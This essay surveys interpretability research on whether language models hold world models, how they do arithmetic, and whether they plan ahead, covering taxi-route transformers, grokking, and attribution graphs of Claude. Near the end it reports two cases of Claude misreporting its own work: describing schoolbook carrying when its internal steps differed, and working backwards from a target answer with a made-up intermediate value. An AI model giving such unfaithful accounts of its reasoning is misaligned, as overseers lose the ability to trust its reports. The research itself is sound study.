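All three did very well by the usual measures. The next move they rated most likely was legal almost every time, and a linear probe identified the taxi's current intersection more than 90% of the time. The transformer trained on shortest routes found the shortest route between new pairs of points 97% of the time.

Vafa and colleagues then used a stricter test. Suppose one taxi drives two blocks north and one block east, while another drives one block east and two blocks north. On a regular grid they end up at the same corner. If they also have the same destination, every continuation open to one is open to the other. The researchers gave a transformer both routes and checked whether it accepted the same continuations after each. A continuation counted as accepted if the transformer gave each move in it a probability above 1%. In a companion test, the two routes ended in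 different places, and the researchers checked whether the transformer could identify sequences of moves that were possible from one place but not from the other. They also replaced some of the transformer's chosen moves with random legal ones, as if the driver had met a closed road, and counted how often the whole route stayed valid.

| Training routes | Same place, same continuations | Different places told apart | Valid routes with 10% detours | Valid routes with 75% detours |
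|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Shortest with variation | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.74 |

A transformer with a perfect map would score 1 throughout. The two trained on shortest routes gave excellent directions when there were no detours, but their performance dropped sharply after a few.

The researchers also drew the street map implied by 6,400 routes from the transformer trained on random walks. Their procedure added a false street only when Manhattan's real streets could not explain a route. The map still had streets labelled northwest that ran east, and others that would need flyovers. When the researchers put random errors into correct routes at the transformer's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to Manhattan. Random errors alone therefore do not explain the transformer's mistakes.

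The same logic applies to models trained on ordinary text. In one puzzle, three people sit in three seats, and clues narrow down who sits where. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues allowed only one seating. But when two different sets of clues left the same seatings possible, GPT-4 often gave different answers about which further clues could follow. It scored 0.21 on this test, where 1 is perfect.

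### A good map and a lost driver

A transformer could fail these tests because its map is wrong, or because it has a good map but fails to track its position on it. *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) examines the inside of the transformer trained on random walks to find out which.

The researchers found a separate direction for almost every intersection, and could read 99.6% of the intersections with at least 90% accuracy. To test whether the transformer used these directions, they chose pairs of intersections that were each one move from the destination but required different moves. When the taxi reached the first intersection, they subtracted its direction from the activations and added the direction of the second. The transformer then chose the correct move for the second intersection in 93% of 200 cases, compared with 8% when they used the directions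 of random intersections and 0% without the edit.

Streets were harder to find. The researchers added the direction for an intersection, gave the transformer a move, and checked which intersection's direction grew the most. That intersection was the correct next one for 76.6% of the streets they tested. The transformer separately represents the direction to the destination. When the researchers removed this representation, the moves stayed legal but the taxi was much worse at reaching distant destinations.

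They traced the failures to superposition. More than 4,500 intersections share a few hundred dimensions, so their directions overlap. On familiar rides, the signal for the true position is the strongest. It becomes much weaker when a ride has gone on for at least 60 moves and the destination is still at least 20 moves away. Another intersection's signal can then exceed it, and the transformer proposes a move that is legal there but not at the taxi's real position. These conditions held at 0.1% of the positions in rides like the training ones, but at 5.4% in rides like those used to draw the impossible map.

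This also changes what failing the same-corner test means. In all 146 pairs of routes that Beckmann and colleagues examined, the activations after both routes gave the correct shared intersection. Yet 94 pairs failed the test because the transformer lost track of its position later, during the continuation. Continually strengthening the signal for the true position raised the test score from 0.52 to 0.69 and the success rate on rides with detours from 63% to 72%. These gains support the explanation but leave many failures unexplained, so either the correction was too crude or the transformer has other problems besides losing its position.

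The original conclusion is much better supported for the other two transformers. In the one trained on shortest routes, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably read only 12.7% of the intersections. A network can therefore give excellent directions with a very poor map. Training on random walks, which cover far more of the possible turns, produces a better map than training on efficient routes.

The training goal matters too. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) trains transformers to predict their own next internal state as well as the next token. Beckmann and colleagues compared two small transformers trained on random walks, one with this extra goal and one without. A probe recovered the correct next intersection 95% of the time from the first and 82% from the second.

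### Orbits without gravity

In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler could predict where a planet would be because he knew that its orbit was an ellipse. Isaac Newton's law of gravitation explained why the orbit was an ellipse and also applied to other problems. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* tests whether a transformer that predicts orbits has also learned Newton's law. The researchers trained it on 10 million simulated solar systems, and its predictions for new ones had an R² above 0.9999.

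Their test again compares histories that end in the same state, but it measures how the network learns something new. A simple case is a walker on a line of five positions. From the first position, "right, right, left" and "right" both lead to the second. The researchers give each position a random label, 0 or 1, and train the network further on a few labelled examples. If the network has organised what it learned around the walker's position, it should give both histories the same label. A transformer whose preferred moves were always legal scored only 0.48 out of 1 on treating identical positions alike.

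For an orbit, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies. The transformer again generalised badly, with different answers for very similar states and similar answers for very different ones. The researchers also trained it to predict the force on each planet, which Newton's law gives as

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. They then used software to find the formula that best fitted the predicted forces in each of five samples of solar systems. The software found five different formulas, all wrong. One was the cosine of the cosine of a mass multiplied by 2.19, with no distance in it at all. When the researchers gave a simpler predictor the true state, the same method recovered Newton's law every time.

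This test may be partly unfair, because the orbits contain little information about a planet's mass. Gravity pulls a heavier planet proportionally harder, so its mass has almost no effect on its path. The transformer could hardly have learned to predict a force that depends on that mass. But this doesn't explain why a formula would leave out the distance, which the transformer could work out from the positions in its input. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) describes the reason for the failure as unclear and investigates which built-in assumptions would help a transformer learn the law.

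The test also measures what a network reuses for a new task, which isn't the same as what it represents. A network could represent velocity well and still come to rely on an easier cue during further training. Still, the result should discourage anyone who hopes to discover new physical laws inside a network that predicts well.

### How a partial world model should fail

A network that tracks only some parts of a situation should handle unfamiliar inputs that differ only in those parts, and fail when the answer depends on the others. The taxi transformer trained on random walks behaves like such a partial model. It produced valid routes 97% of the time when random detours replaced half its moves, but it lost track of its position on long rides that were still far from their destination. Even then, mistaking one corner for another usually did no harm, because the transformer gives similar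 directions at corners with the same legal moves.

Robertson and Wolff (2025), in *LLM world models are mental*, found a similar pattern in models trained on ordinary text. They described pulley systems in TikZ, a language for drawing diagrams with typed commands, and asked the models for each system's mechanical advantage. A system with a mechanical advantage of 2 halves the force needed to lift a weight. The answers ranged from 1 to 5, and the four models, which included GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, were right only 23% to 26% of the time. Their estimates mostly followed the number of pulleys and were not affected by rope thickness or ceiling height, which don't matter. Counting pulleys is a reasonable heuristic because systems with more pulleys usually have a greater mechanical advantage.

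Robertson and Wolff then paired each working system with a broken one that had the same number of pulleys, so counting pulleys could not identify the working one. When the parts of the broken system were scattered at random, the models picked the working system 81% of the time. When the broken system looked properly connected but passed no force to the weight, the two models still available scored 51%, where guessing would give 50%. Claude 3 Opus fell from 92% to 46%. The models could apparently tell a connected system from scattered parts, but could not follow the force along the rope. The wording of the question also changed between the experiments, which may explain part of the drop, and all these models are now old.

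*CIVWORLDBENCH* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which computer-controlled civilisations trade, expand and fight. The models were asked to forecast quantities such as a civilisation's wealth, and to rank the civilisations on hidden personality traits such as aggression. The researchers also changed something in a saved game, such as the contents of a treasury, ran the game with and without the change, and asked the models to predict the difference.

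In the table, 0 means no better than extending the current trend (for forecasts), guessing (for traits) or predicting that the change has no effect (for effect sizes).

| | Forecasts | Hidden traits | Size of an effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 0.37 | −0.01 | −0.25 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.33 | 0.17 | −0.08 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.27 | 0.23 | −0.60 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with a manual and tools | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
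| Estimated best possible score | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.39 |

GLM-5.3 made the best forecasts of the eleven models but could not identify the traits behind them. Most models predicted the direction of an effect better than chance, but all eleven would have estimated its size more accurately by predicting no effect. They overreacted, and generally changed their forecasts as much after a trivial edit as after a real one. This resembles a failure of the same-corner test, because the models treated two nearly identical states as different.

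The models struggled partly because they did not know how this version of the game works. Li, Yu and colleagues had changed how its computer players behave, so even a thorough knowledge of Freeciv from the web would have been partly wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol's overall score rose from 28% to 51% of the estimated maximum when it had a manual of the game's rules and of patterns from other games, along with tools for using them.

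## Arithmetic: general methods and rules of thumb

The models that judged pulley systems by counting pulleys used a rule of thumb instead of memorising the systems or working out the forces in them. Arithmetic shows more exactly what can lie between memorising and understanding, because researchers know several ways to get the right answer and can look for each one inside a network. They have found that a small network replaced memorised sums with a general method, and that some large language models combine many narrow rules.

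### A clock with 113 hours

Five hours after 9 o'clock, a twelve-hour clock shows 2 o'clock. This is addition modulo 12, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. Each number from 0 to 112 had its own token, and nothing in the input showed that 8 comes after 7. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible questions.

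The trained network adds numbers by turning them into angles. If a full circle has 113 steps, each step is about 3.19 degrees, so 100 is at 318.6 degrees and 20 is at 63.7 degrees. These angles add up to 382.3 degrees, which is one full turn plus 22.3 degrees, the position of 7.

The network represents an angle by its cosine and sine. If w is the size of one step, the token vector for a contains cos(wa) and sin(wa), and the vector for b contains cos(wb) and sin(wb). The attention and MLP layers combine them using two standard identities:

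cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

The output matrix then scores each possible answer c:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

For each c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers stored in the matrix, so this last step is a weighted sum. A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns. That happens when a + b − c is a multiple of 113, so the correct remainder gets the highest score.

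With a single circle, the correct answer would score 1, barely more than its neighbours' 0.998. The network therefore adds up the scores from five circles, whose steps are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times as large. If all five count equally, the correct answer scores 5. An answer that is 8 too high still scores 0.998 on the first circle, but −0.99 on the second and only 1.4 in total.

Nanda and colleagues found this method in the network's parameters. The token vectors had significant components on only 6 of 56 possible circles, and later parts of the network used five of them. The matrix that converts MLP activations into scores consisted almost entirely of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of these five circles. A weighted sum of the five cosines explained 95% of the variation in the final scores.

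Ablations confirmed this. Removing the ten directions from the MLP activations raised the error to 5.27, which is worse than giving all 113 answers the same probability (4.73). Deleting everything except the five circles from the scores reduced the error by 70%.

### From memorising to calculating

The network first memorised its training questions and soon answered them all correctly. Its accuracy on the other questions stayed low until about 10,000 passes through the training data, then rose to nearly 100%. Power, Burda and colleagues had reported such delayed generalisation in small networks in *Grokking* (2022) and named it "grokking".

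Nanda and colleagues found that the change was gradual inside the network, though it looks sudden from the outside. They deleted the five circles from the scores at different stages of training and measured how much worse the network did on its training questions. During the first 1,400 passes, the network didn't depend on the circles. Over the next 8,000, it depended on them increasingly, although its accuracy on new questions hardly changed. It was using both memorised answers and the general method at this stage. The memorised answers then faded, and accuracy on new questions jumped.

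The researchers attribute this to weight decay, which keeps pushing parameters towards zero during training. The general method needs smaller parameters than thousands of memorised answers do, so weight decay favours it once both work. The networks did not grok without weight decay or a similar constraint. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) also describes a memorising circuit alongside a generalising one, and hypothesises that no other kind of circuit matters for the error on this task.

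The network has more than 200,000 parameters, enough to store the whole table of 12,769 answers, so no one could have told from its size which method it used.

Other networks can learn the same task differently. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier studies in which changing the training settings produced different circuits, but it proposes that a single abstract algorithm underlies them.

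Researchers can also overlook a general method by using the wrong mathematics. In networks trained to multiply modulo a prime number, earlier studies found a confusing mixture of all possible circles. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that those studies used a tool suited to addition. The networks turn multiplication into the addition of exponents. Modulo 7, for example, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. Since 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, their product is 3⁵, which is 5. With a tool suited to multiplication, only a few circles appear.

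### Many narrow rules

Large language models learn arithmetic from general text. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied four models with 6 to 70 billion parameters on prompts such as "226 − 68 =". In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads copied the numbers and the operator to the last position, where MLP layers in the upper half of the model produced the answer. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to produce it.

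Most of these neurons responded to a simple pattern. One was active on subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of the numbers in that range. Others responded to patterns such as an even first number. Nikankin and colleagues call these rules heuristics. Their software matched 91% of the most important neurons to at least one type of heuristic, but a match required only 60% overlap, so the labels are approximate.

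No single rule of this kind identifies the answer, 158. But suppose a second neuron favours results between 140 and 165, and a third favours results that end in 8. Then 158 is the only result that all three favour.

Switching off the neurons for one type of heuristic lowered accuracy on the prompts it covered by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. It had less effect on other prompts. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 neurons per layer that matched a given prompt brought accuracy close to zero. A table of memorised sums would not explain why the same neurons help with so many different problems. The researchers conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than memorised answers or a robust algorithm.

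The models' mistakes did not come from a shortage of rules. Prompts that Llama3-8B got wrong matched more neurons, on average, than prompts it got right, but those neurons supported the correct answer slightly less. In Pythia-6.9B, the heuristics developed gradually, and the researchers found no sign that the heuristics had replaced an earlier method. But the earliest version they examined could already do arithmetic well, so they may have missed an earlier change like the one in the small network.

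"Heuristic" usually means a rule that can be wrong, and *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) uses the word in roughly that sense. It defines heuristics from the structure of a task, before looking inside any model. For example, comparing 900 grams with 2 kilograms by looking only at the numbers gives the wrong answer. By contrast, a rule that places 226 − 68 between 150 and 180 is correct but leaves other possible answers. A collection of such rules could be exact if together they always left only one answer, just as Othello-GPT's local rules can together determine the legal moves.

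### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, examined how models represent numbers. They tested three models on all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J answered 80.5% correctly, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%.

In all three, the activation for a number a was close to a weighted combination of nine quantities:

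a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The first gives the number's size, and the others place it on four circles. On the circle with T = 10, the numbers 6, 16 and 36 share one position, so that circle gives the last digit. The circle with T = 2 separates odd numbers from even ones. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, the shape of a spiral staircase.

To test whether the models use this helix, the researchers ran GPT-J on one sum, then replaced the activation for its first number with the one from another sum. At the best layer, this raised the score of the other sum's answer by 8.34. Inserting only the helix approximation raised it by 7.21, while a polynomial with the same number of terms raised it by 3.09. An earlier paper, *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024), had also found that models depend on similar periodic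 features.

According to Kantamneni and Tegmark, GPT-J adds in much the same way as the network with 113 numbers. Attention heads bring the helices for a and b to the last position, MLP layers 14 to 18 build the helix for a + b, and later layers convert it into an answer. The researchers suspect that the model uses trigonometric identities to turn two helices into one, but they could not isolate that step. So there is good evidence that GPT-J represents the numbers and their sum on helices, but weaker evidence that it adds them by rotation. The helix also explained less on some other tasks, such as integer division and multiplication by 1.5.

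A circular or helical shape by itself isn't evidence of calculation, so the intervention on GPT-J is the better evidence. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) cites research that found similar curves for months and years in word2vec, an older system that learns word vectors from which words occur near each other.

*Convergent Evolution* also suggests why models develop circles when they learn addition from scratch. If a number is split into three-digit tokens, a model has to calculate each token of the answer modulo 1,000, which leads to circular representations. If the whole number is one token, other methods work too, and the result depends on the training algorithm.

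The helix and the heuristics may be two descriptions of the same neurons. A neuron that reads the circle with T = 10 will be most active for certain last digits, so Nikankin and colleagues' software could label it a heuristic for those digits. They accept that periodic features contribute but argue that these are only part of a larger mechanism.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic drew an attribution graph of Claude 3.5 Haiku completing "calc: 36+59=". It shows the model estimating the size of the sum along one path and calculating its last digit along another.

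On the first path, features for the approximate size of each number activate a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60. This activates a feature for sums near 92. On the second path, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for that pair of digits, which activates features for sums ending in 5. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so features that combine the two paths favour it.

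The feature for the pair 6 and 9 works like an entry in a small lookup table. A network of this kind can't get from two digits to their sum in one step, because each feature adds up its inputs and is active only if the total is positive. A feature meant to detect sums of 5 would need positive totals for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Together, those two problems have the same first and second digits as 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so the two pairs of totals must add up to the same amount. At least one of the totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 must then be positive, so the feature would wrongly respond to a sum of 4 or 6. Features for particular pairs of digits avoid this problem.

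The researchers tested the graph by suppressing features. When they suppressed the feature for a number ending in 6, Claude answered 98, as if both numbers ended in 9. This also weakened the rest of the last-digit path but left the estimate near 92 mostly intact, so the two paths are at least partly separate. When they suppressed the feature for a number ending in 9, Claude answered 91, which doesn't fit the same pattern, because two numbers ending in 6 would give a sum ending in 2.

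Claude also uses the same table entry, the one for 6 and 9, outside sums. The entry is active in a table of astronomical observations, where one observation began at minute 6 and the earlier ones lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the next number is likely to be 45. It also helps Claude date volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal began was 1959, and 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the entry with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. If Claude had recalled a memorised citation, this replacement should not have changed the date in the way addition predicts.

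*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama, too, reuses base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts, even though addition on a circle would seem to suit them better.

### Claude's own explanation

After Claude answered 95, the researchers asked how it got there. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. This is the method taught in schools, but the graph for its answer contained the same features as before, with an estimate of the sum and a separate last digit.

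The researchers trace the mismatch to how the model learned each skill. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but it learned to add because training strengthened whatever internal steps produced correct answers. Those steps need not match the explanations.

Someone who pictures the model as a mind might take Claude's reply as a report of what had just happened. The reply correctly explains how to add 36 and 59, but it is poor evidence of how Claude added them. In the schoolbook method, the tens digit depends on the carry from the last digits, but Claude's estimate near 92 remained mostly intact when the researchers suppressed the last-digit path. This is one example, and attribution graphs can miss parts of a computation.

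Models may be able to learn to describe their own workings better. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) trained models to answer questions about mechanisms that interpretability methods had found inside them. It reports evidence that their explanations drew on privileged access to information about themselves that an outside observer would lack.

### Several methods in one model

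A transformer can easily use several methods at once because its components add their contributions. A neuron that narrows the range of possible answers, a table entry for two digits and a memorised answer can all raise the score of the same token. Training strengthens each method that reduces the error, even if that method couldn't produce the answer alone.

This may also explain why large models keep their heuristics. The small network had only one task, and a single method covered all of it. A general-purpose model's training data contains "7 × 8 = 56" many times but doesn't contain most six-digit sums, so the model can benefit from both storing answers and calculating new ones.

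A method that works on new sums may not extend to longer numbers. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) examined Llama-3.2-1B after further training on arithmetic. Probes could recover the last digit of each number being added, but almost no trace of the last digit of the sum. Accuracy fell sharply on numbers with more digits, even when the internal representation had improved. According to the paper, longer numbers test two abilities at once, because a model has to represent a number correctly before it can apply any method to it.

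### Whether larger models rely less on heuristics

*Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (Sato, 2026) tested seven Qwen2.5 models on every multiplication from 1 × 1 to 99 × 99. The table shows three of the models. The third column gives the correlation between how often a problem appears in a large collection of web text and whether the model got it right. The last column gives the share of errors in which the answer was off by a multiple of 10, up to 100.

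| Parameters | Correct answers | Correlation with frequency | Errors of 10, 20 … 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 55.0% | 0.27 | 58% |
| 7 billion | 93.2% | 0.11 | 84% |
| 72 billion | 98.6% | 0.04 | 90% |

The smallest model gave 2 as the answer to 1 × 1. Sato ordered the problems by their larger number, and the 32-billion-parameter model's first mistake in that order was 34 × 29. It answered 1,006 instead of 986, which looks like a carrying error. Carrying also made problems relatively harder for larger models. Sato concludes that models move from memorisation towards algorithmic reasoning as they get larger.

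The first half of that conclusion has better evidence than the second. Some of the fall in correlation is expected, because the largest model made only 141 errors, which left little variation to explain. Errors of 10 or 20 could come from long multiplication with a faulty carry. They could also come from getting the last digit right and the estimate slightly wrong, if the models multiply the way Claude adds, by combining a last digit with an estimate. Sato tested only the models' answers, which aren't enough to tell which method the models used.

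Evidence from inside models gives less support for a change of method. Nikankin and colleagues found heuristics in both Llama3-70B and the 8-billion-parameter version, and switching off the matching neurons impaired arithmetic in both. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) studied how models learn to add several numbers, such as 811 + 856 + 239 + 313. Models with 10 to 100 million parameters and a one-billion-parameter Pythia model all learned the digits in the reverse of the order people use. Training on sums written out by place value changed how the models learned but did not fully remove the problem. These models are too small to show what happens in the largest ones.

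Sato also measured how large the numbers could get before each model made a mistake. The Qwen2.5 models with 32 and 72 billion parameters both got 98.6% of the problems right, but the smaller model made no mistakes on numbers up to 33 and the larger one made none up to 42. GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025, made none up to 126 when asked to give only the answer, without a calculator. Its first mistake was on 127 × 82, where its answer was 100 too low.

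## Planning ahead and reasoning without written steps

When GPT-5.2 has to answer 127 × 82 directly, its layers must do nearly all the computation before the first digit appears. Chat models usually solve harder problems by first writing out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, which they can reread as they continue. Someone who pictures a model as a mind would expect it to take unwritten steps and to represent words beyond the next one, while someone who pictures it as autocomplete would expect neither.

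### Dallas, Texas and Austin

To complete "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a model can combine two facts: Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin. It could also have memorised a direct link between Dallas and Austin, since many texts mention both. Lindsey and colleagues drew an attribution graph for this prompt in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". The graph also contains direct connections from Dallas to Austin, so the model uses the direct link as well.

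The researchers then changed parts of the computation. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named the capital of another state. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model wrote something other than a capital. They also found California features by running the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. When they substituted these for the Texas features, the model answered "Sacramento".

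A memorised link from Dallas to Austin can't explain that answer, so the second step must have used whatever state the researchers supplied. But the swap doesn't show how much the memorised link contributed to the original answer.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are successes. They say that even in these cases they found only a small fraction of the mechanism. The Dallas example therefore shows that the model can take an unwritten step, but not how often it does. The prompts where the method failed aren't evidence against such steps, because the method may have missed them.

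### A rhyme chosen before the line

Lindsey and colleagues also gave Claude the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and Claude wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit" as the second. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected it to choose a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line.

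These features also affected the words leading up to the rhyme. The "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, which helped produce "like". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". They also added features for "rabbit" or "green" at the start of a line in 25 other poems, and the line ended in the matching word 70% of the time. In one poem, adding "green" changed "Illuminating the peaceful night" to "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

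Next-token training allows a model to plan a rhyme before it writes the line, although the autocomplete metaphor rules this out. When the model predicts "rabbit" at the end of the line, attention lets it use activations computed at the preceding line break. Training on an error in that prediction therefore also adjusts the parameters that produced those activations, and it can strengthen any computation at the line break that helps predict the end of the line.

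The researchers found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, the model may not have planned, or their tool may have had no feature for the planned word.

### How far ahead models plan

A simple way to measure planning is to train a probe to predict later tokens from a single activation. According to *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025), an early probe of this kind could recover likely tokens four positions ahead in GPT-2, but only from some layers. This signal was generally weak in small models and modest in larger ones. But a probe may succeed because the text is predictable, so its success doesn't show that the model has planned the later word.

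*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) uses a stricter definition. A model plans only if it represents a specific later word or concept, and this representation both causes the model to write that word or concept and shapes the text leading up to it. For example, a model that is going to write "accountant" has to write "an" before it, not "a". Among Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, this ability grew with size, and the 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter models had only the beginnings of it. On rhyming couplets, the models often identified a rhyme early, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead.

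*Where's the Plan?* (2026) also studied couplets and found that most of the open models it tested had information about the rhyme at the line break but didn't use it. These models, including every Qwen3 model up to 32 billion parameters and every Llama-3 model up to 70 billion, relied on the last word of the first line throughout. The rabbit example therefore isn't representative of language models in general.

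How far ahead a model plans also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) compressed models' activations into short codes, measured how much information the codes shared with the output, and found no single planning distance across artificial grammars, path-finding and ordinary text. Predictions depended most on recent computation, although earlier computation still contributed. The models also kept information about correct continuations they did not use, such as a second valid route in path-finding.

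Models seem to plan only a short way ahead when they write out their reasoning. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) tried to predict up to eight later tokens of a chain of thought from one activation. The correct token was among the top five guesses more than half the time for the next two positions, but not for later ones. On some tasks, activations at the start also revealed no precise plan for the whole solution. The method could have missed a plan in a form it couldn't read, but the results fit the idea that models work out much of a solution as they write it.

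The written steps don't always show how the model reached its answer. In another case that Lindsey and colleagues traced, Claude started from a target answer and worked backwards, making up an intermediate value that would lead to it.

### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026), which describes a method called the Jacobian lens. For any activation, the lens lists the words that the activation generally makes the model more likely to write, either immediately or later. Researchers can use it without choosing a word in advance or training a sparse autoencoder.

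The method starts by asking how the final layer would change if an earlier activation changed very slightly. The answer is a matrix called a Jacobian. Each entry gives the change in one number of the final vector per unit of change in one number of the earlier activation. The researchers average these matrices for each layer:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

Here h_ℓ,t is the activation at layer ℓ and position t, and h_final,t′ is the final vector at the same position or a later one. The average covers all such pairs of positions in 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each.

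Averaging separates a general tendency from the peculiarities of one prompt. Suppose increasing an activation by 0.1 in some direction raises the score of "spider" by 0.3 in one prompt and by 0.1 in another. The slopes are 3 and 1, so their average is 2. If the slopes were 3 and −3, the average would be zero, and the lens would not associate that direction with "spider".

To read an activation, the researchers compute

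lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Here W_U is the model's output matrix, norm rescales the vector, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J_ℓ. It gives similar results in the last layers but often produces meaningless fragments in earlier ones.

The lens gives each token in the vocabulary its own direction at each layer. The J-space is the set of activations that researchers can build by adding positive amounts of a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. They can split any activation into its closest match in the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in activations.

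Most of the results are for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The listed words are mostly noise in the first third of its layers and mainly the next token in the last few. In the layers between, they often name something that is in neither the prompt nor the answer. For example, when Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the intermediate results 21 and then 42 reached the top of the list in earlier layers than the answer, 49.

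### Five tests of a workspace

According to global workspace theory in neuroscience, the brain consists of many specialised processes that work separately and unconsciously. Information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that all of them can read. Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the J-space has five properties that the theory associates with conscious information. In most of the tests, they swapped one word's direction for another's and left the rest of the activation unchanged.

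| Property | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Available for report | Ask Claude to think of a sport and name it, then swap "Soccer" for "Rugby" | Claude names rugby |
| Open to control | Ask Claude to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copies a sentence about a painting | "Orange" appears in the J-space but not in the text |
| Used in reasoning | Ask how many legs the animal that spins webs has, then swap "spider" for "ant" | The answer changes from 8 to 6 |
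| Usable for many purposes | Ask for the capital, language and continent of France, then swap "France" for "China" | All three answers change to match |
| Needed only for some tasks | Show Claude a Spanish passage, then swap "Spanish" for "French" | Claude says the passage is in French but continues it in Spanish |

The first test was partly bound to succeed, because the researchers chose the directions for their effect on words. So they also found a vector for each concept without using the lens, and split it into its J-space part and the rest. The J-space part held only 6% to 7% of the variation. Swapping the J-space part brought the new word into the model's five most likely answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% for swapping the rest at the same strength.

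The reasoning test is more surprising because the method doesn't guarantee that a direction promoting the word "spider" will affect a count of legs. Swaps of this kind gave the intended answer to 70% of 50 two-step questions in Sonnet 4.5 and to 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. The model seems to use "spider" before it has worked out "8", because swapping the animal took effect earlier than swapping the number, typically by about 17% of the model's depth. If the direction for "spider" already contained some of the direction for "8", both swaps should take effect at the same depth.

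The same procedure worked on a planned rhyme. After "The soldier marched into the night", Claude's second line ended in "the coming fight". The lens showed "fight" at the start of that line, and when the researchers swapped it for "light", the ending became "morning light". The change from "coming" to "morning" matters most because that word comes before the rhyme. Lindsey and colleagues found the same pattern with "rabbit", in a different model and with another method.

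The evidence for general usefulness is weaker. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 swaps produced the intended answer, and doubling their strength raised this to 101. Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or its directions for them may not match those of the number tokens.

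The last test shows that a model can use the same information in two ways. The character count that Claude uses to decide where to break a line didn't appear in the J-space while Claude was continuing a text, but it did when Claude was asked for the count. Replacing numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties changed Claude's answer from 46 to 65 but didn't move the line break.

### What Claude loses without its J-space

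To suppress the J-space as a whole, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest word directions at every position, across a range of layers. They kept the directions for words the model was about to write. The model's predictions changed little at most positions in ordinary text. But its accuracy on two-step questions fell from almost perfect to nearly zero when the researchers used the widest range of layers.

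Claude could still classify the sentiment of a text, judge grammar, find an answer in a passage and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before. It did much worse at analogies, translation, summaries, sonnets and a simple cipher, scoring well below the intact Haiku 4.5. Its performance on mathematical word problems dropped less when it could write out its working than when it had to answer directly. The written working can apparently hold intermediate results that would otherwise have to stay in the J-space.

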